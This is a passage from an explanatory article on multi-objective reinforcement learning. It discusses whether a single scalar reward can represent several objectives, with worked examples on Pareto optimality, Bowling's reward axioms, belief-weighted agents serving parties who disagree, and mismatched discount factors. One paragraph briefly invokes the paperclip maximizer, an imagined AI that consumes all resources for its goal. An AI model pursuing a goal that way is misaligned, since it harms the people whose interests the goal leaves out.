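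The theory behind these methods often guarantees less than a Pareto front. He and Maghsudi prove that their algorithm converges to a Pareto stationary point, which they describe as a point where no objective can improve without harming another. But in general, stationarity rules out only small changes that improve every objective to first order. For example, suppose a policy computes its action probabilities with a softmax, and its probability of playing C has fallen to nearly zero. If it plays A and B equally often, any small change that helps one objective hurts the other, so the policy is stationary even though always playing C dominates it when c = 5/6.

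The penalty for diverging from the original model also keeps policies off the Pareto front. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) includes this penalty in the training objective for every weight vector. The merged policy above is optimal when the penalty is included, but it earns 0.81 on each objective, while always playing C earns 0.83.

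## Can one scalar reward stand in for several objectives?

In his 2004 reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected total of one numerical (scalar) reward. Silver, Singh and colleagues went further in *Reward is enough* (2021) and argued that all the abilities we associate with intelligence serve to maximize such a reward. For example, an agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles might have to learn about tides, use tools and persuade people to help. Silver and colleagues regard multi-objective learning as a special case, since one reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives.

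In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that weighted sums miss some undominated policies and that no single number represents a lexicographic order. They also argued that a single reward makes it hard to adapt when priorities change. Suppose an agent in the three-action example at c = 5/6 has seen only the weighted rewards 0.9, 0.1 and 0.83 for A, B and C. If the user's weights switch from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), the agent can't work out the best action from these rewards, but an agent that stored the reward vectors can switch to B at once.

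Vamplew and colleagues also argue that animals' brains value food more when the animals are hungry. This argument is weaker, because a scalar reward can depend on how hungry the animal is. They add that pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours, which is a more serious difficulty if it means that the objectives have different discount factors.

They also compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximizer, an imagined superintelligence that consumes all available resources to make paperclips. A list of rewards is no safer than a single reward if every entry leaves out the same harm, but separate entries make it easier to see which trade-off an agent made and to correct it after something goes wrong.

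### A reward exists, but can anyone write it down in advance?

Showing that a suitable reward exists is easy. If the agent may randomize, every undominated policy maximizes a weighted sum of the objectives with positive weights. Even when no weighted sum works, as for C at c = 1/3 among the constant policies, a reward of 1 for C and 0 for everything else makes C optimal. The same construction works for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. But it does not help the designer find a good policy, because the designer must already know the policy to construct the reward.

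It is much harder to choose the right reward before seeing the available trade-offs. Suppose a user wants the worst-off objective to do as well as possible, so C is the best choice whenever c is at least 1/2. A designer who guesses weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gets C if c = 5/6 but A if c = 0.55, because A scores 0.7 and C only 0.55. Equal weights select C in both cases, but only because the example is symmetric. If A earned (2, 0), equal weights would select A even at c = 5/6, although the user would still want C.

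Vamplew and colleagues make a similar distinction. They point out that even if a squirrel's behaviour maximizes some reward for "survival", an engineer would still have to work out how to build that reward. They expect separate rewards to be easier to specify, and propose that people review an agent's behaviour and adjust the trade-off as they learn more. The argument is reasonable, but they don't test it experimentally.

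Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, proves that some utility function has the same best policies as a user's preferences if the user can compare any two returns, the comparisons are transitive, and a best policy exists from each state. These conditions cover lexicographic orders, so the objection that a utility function cannot represent such orders applies to ranking all returns but not to choosing a policy.

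However, the utility function in the proof assigns positive utilities to the best returns and 0 to all others, so it again requires knowing the answer in advance. It is also generally not a weighted sum, so it doesn't provide a reward for each step.

The theorem is also meant to cover users who care about average utility, but it fails for them. Suppose the agent acts once, choosing between A and B, and the user prefers policies whose probability of choosing A is closer to 1/2. The only best policy is then to choose each with probability 1/2. But the average utility of this policy is the average of the utilities of A and B, so it can be optimal only if A and B are optimal too. The error in the proof is that it assigns average utilities to different distributions as if they were independent.

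### Which preferences fit a scalar reward?

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give exact conditions for Sutton's hypothesis. They start with preferences between probability distributions over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. A suitable reward exists if and only if these preferences satisfy five axioms:

- **Completeness:** any two distributions are comparable, although they may be equally good.
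- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if Y ranks between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- **Temporal indifference:** putting the same step t before two possible futures multiplies the strength of preference between them by a factor γ(t), which depends only on that step.

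The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. The fifth makes it possible to calculate the utility of a history one step at a time:

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h).

Here r(t) is the reward for the step, and the discount factor γ(t) lies between 0 and 1.

Domination violates completeness because it leaves A and B unranked. There is also no reward whose optimal policies are exactly the Pareto-optimal ones. At c = 5/6, a reward that makes both A and B optimal also makes their mixtures optimal, although C dominates the even mixture. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves more generally that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the agent's latest experience.

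Bowling and colleagues show that a minimum requirement on one objective can violate independence. In the three-action example at c = 1/3, a user who wants the highest first objective with an average of at least 0.3 on the second prefers C to A, because A fails the requirement. Mixing each equally with B gives averages of (1/2, 1/2) for A and (1/6, 2/3) for C. Both mixtures meet the requirement, and the one with A is better on the first objective, so the preference reverses.

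The best policy for this user plays A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It maximizes the equally weighted sum, but so does every other mixture of A and B, including always playing A. An agent trained on that sum could therefore violate the requirement.

The best argument for fixed weights in an agent that serves several people is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Pitis (2023) states in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. If the first four axioms hold for each person's preferences and for the agent's, and the agent is indifferent between two options whenever all the people are, then the agent's utility is a weighted sum of theirs plus a constant, with the same weights in every state. But the theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities.

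### When the parties have different beliefs

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) show what can happen without that assumption. A robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Dividing these values by 30 gives the payoffs of the three-action example with c = 2/3, where A gives Alice the whole cake, B gives it to Bob and C splits it equally. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

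Halving the cake gives Alice and Bob 20 each. But both would prefer a robot that gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, because each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from that policy. Whatever the colour, giving everything to Alice is optimal only if her weight is at least 2/3, and giving everything to Bob is optimal only if her weight is at most 1/3, so no fixed weights produce this policy.

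The solution is to let the weights depend on what the robot observes:

1. Before the cake arrives, an undominated policy maximizes w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some weights. Each expectation uses that person's own beliefs.
2. Splitting this sum by the possible observations o gives Σ ( w₁P₁(o) E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o) E₂[U₂ | o] ).
3. The robot can choose a different action after each observation, so it should maximize each term separately. After observing o, the weight of person j is therefore proportional to wⱼPⱼ(o).

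With equal initial weights and a red cake, the new weights are proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob. Rescaled to add up to 1, Alice's weight is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.1.

| Decision after seeing red | Weighted score |
|---|---|
| All to Alice | 0.9 × 30 = 27 |
| Half each | 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20 |
| All to Bob | 0.1 × 30 = 3 |

This is the same calculation as Bayes' rule, with the initial weights in place of prior probabilities. If Alice gave a second observation a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.1, her weight would rise to 81 times his. Smaller disagreements may not change what the robot does. With predictions of 0.6 and 0.4, Alice's weight after a red cake would be 0.6, and the robot would still halve the cake.

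Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested such an agent on a small grid representing a frozen lake. One party believed that every move would succeed, and the other believed that each move would fail with probability 0.2. The two parties wanted the agent to reach different goals. The agent first headed for the second party's goal, then turned towards the first party's goal after eight successful moves in a row. Eight successes have a probability of 1 under the first party's beliefs and 0.8⁸, or about 17%, under the second party's, so they had increased the first party's relative weight about sixfold.

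When the lake really was slippery, the agent's first move failed. The first party had assigned this failure zero probability, so its weight fell permanently to zero.

### Is the bet fair, and would the parties keep to it?

Alice and Bob both agree to the bet, and each expects to gain from it. They cannot both be right, because their payoffs always add up to 30 and so cannot both average 27. If the true probability of a red cake is q, Alice gets 30q on average and Bob gets 30(1 − q). Whenever q is between 1/3 and 2/3, both would do better by halving the cake. So a bet that is undominated when each person judges it by their own beliefs may still be dominated under the true probabilities.

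Pitis therefore argues that the result is bad for the group when the agent knows more than the people it serves, and that these people should first try to agree on the probabilities. Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. They call this assumption critical, since people who learn of such a strong disagreement would normally reconsider. If Alice were more confident only because she had seen the baker's order, the bet would reward her for having better information, regardless of who needs the cake.

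The loser also has a reason to back out. Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing from the agreement but would get 20 from halving the cake. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the agreement works only if the parties are still willing to honour it after the bets are settled. In the frozen-lake experiment, Desai and colleagues tracked how much reward the losing party still expected. When the second party lost, its estimate stayed high until the agent changed direction, then dropped sharply. That party would be most tempted to stop cooperating at that point.

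A minimum weight for each party would limit the loss, but it would also limit the gains that made the bet attractive. If neither weight could fall below 0.35, the robot would always halve the cake, and Alice and Bob would both start out expecting to do worse than they would with the bet.

### When objectives have different discount factors

Weights also have to change when one objective is more patient than another. Let Vᵢ be the discounted return on objective i from step t onwards. Seen from the start, the part of the weighted total that remains is

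w₁γ₁ᵗV₁ + w₂γ₂ᵗV₂.

If two objectives have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, the second objective's relative weight grows by a factor of 0.99/0.9 = 1.1 at every step. After 20 steps it has grown 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7-fold, so weights that started at 0.5 each are now about 0.13 and 0.87.

In the three-action example at c = 5/6, B is better than C once the second objective's weight is more than five times the first's. If the weights start equal, the best plan is therefore to play C for 17 steps and then B forever. This plan scores 104.3, compared with 91.7 for always playing C.

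Always playing C is now dominated. It returns (8.33, 83.33), while playing A for 18 steps and then B forever returns (8.50, 83.45). This happens because the discount factors differ, which also lets policies with memory achieve average returns that simpler policies cannot. With a shared discount factor, memory adds no new average returns, and no policy dominates C at c = 5/6.

Pitis illustrates the danger of fixed weights with the example of a person who chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9.

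| Plan | Total value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then work | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But if the person reconsiders each day with the same weights, the best plan is always to play that day and start work the next. They end up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table. If the weights instead shift to 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work after the first day, play is worth 0.25 and work 0.27, so the person starts working as planned.

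Pitis proves that fixed weights cannot solve this in general. To stay consistent, an agent with fixed weights and its own discount factor γ must value the future after one step at γ(w₁V₁ + w₂V₂). But under the original plan, that future is worth w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂. If both weights are nonzero, these values are equal for all V₁ and V₂ only when γ₁ = γ₂ = γ.

### What enlarging the state costs

A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that the agent should include the missing information in its state. When the objectives have different discount factors, Pitis adds one number per objective to the state, which tracks the product of that objective's discount factors so far relative to the agent's own. If the discount factors are constant, the agent only needs to count the steps. When the parties have different beliefs, the agent must track how probable each party considered the observations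 so far.

Desai and colleagues turn the case where parties have different beliefs into an ordinary problem with a single reward. They add a hidden variable that specifies which party's beliefs are correct, and they reward the agent according to that party's utility. The initial weights become the variable's prior probabilities. A scalar reward can therefore still represent the parties' objectives, but it depends on the hidden variable as well as the original state.

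The larger state makes planning and learning harder. Desai and colleagues had to plan with a set of 331 possible beliefs even for their small grid. Their method also needs an explicit probability model from each party, which few people could provide for a complicated environment.

When the discount factors differ, enlarging the state also permanently commits the agent to the preferences held on the first day. Suppose Alice and Bob share a household robot, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99 and equal initial weights. After 50 days, Bob's weight is about 117 times Alice's. The robot then nearly ignores Alice, even though she still cares about the present as much as she did on the first day.

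Pitis proposes two compromises. One resets the weights every N steps. The other, called historical discounting, moves the weights partway back towards the current preferences at each step. A parameter η between 0 and 1 controls how much influence earlier preferences keep.

In a variant of the work and play example, the person gradually comes to value playing once every ten days. At η = 1, the agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by the first day's preferences. At η = 0.95, it plays once, works for 23 days and then plays every ten days, which is worth 3.163 by the same preferences. Giving weight to later preferences therefore loses about 1% of the value by the first day's preferences.
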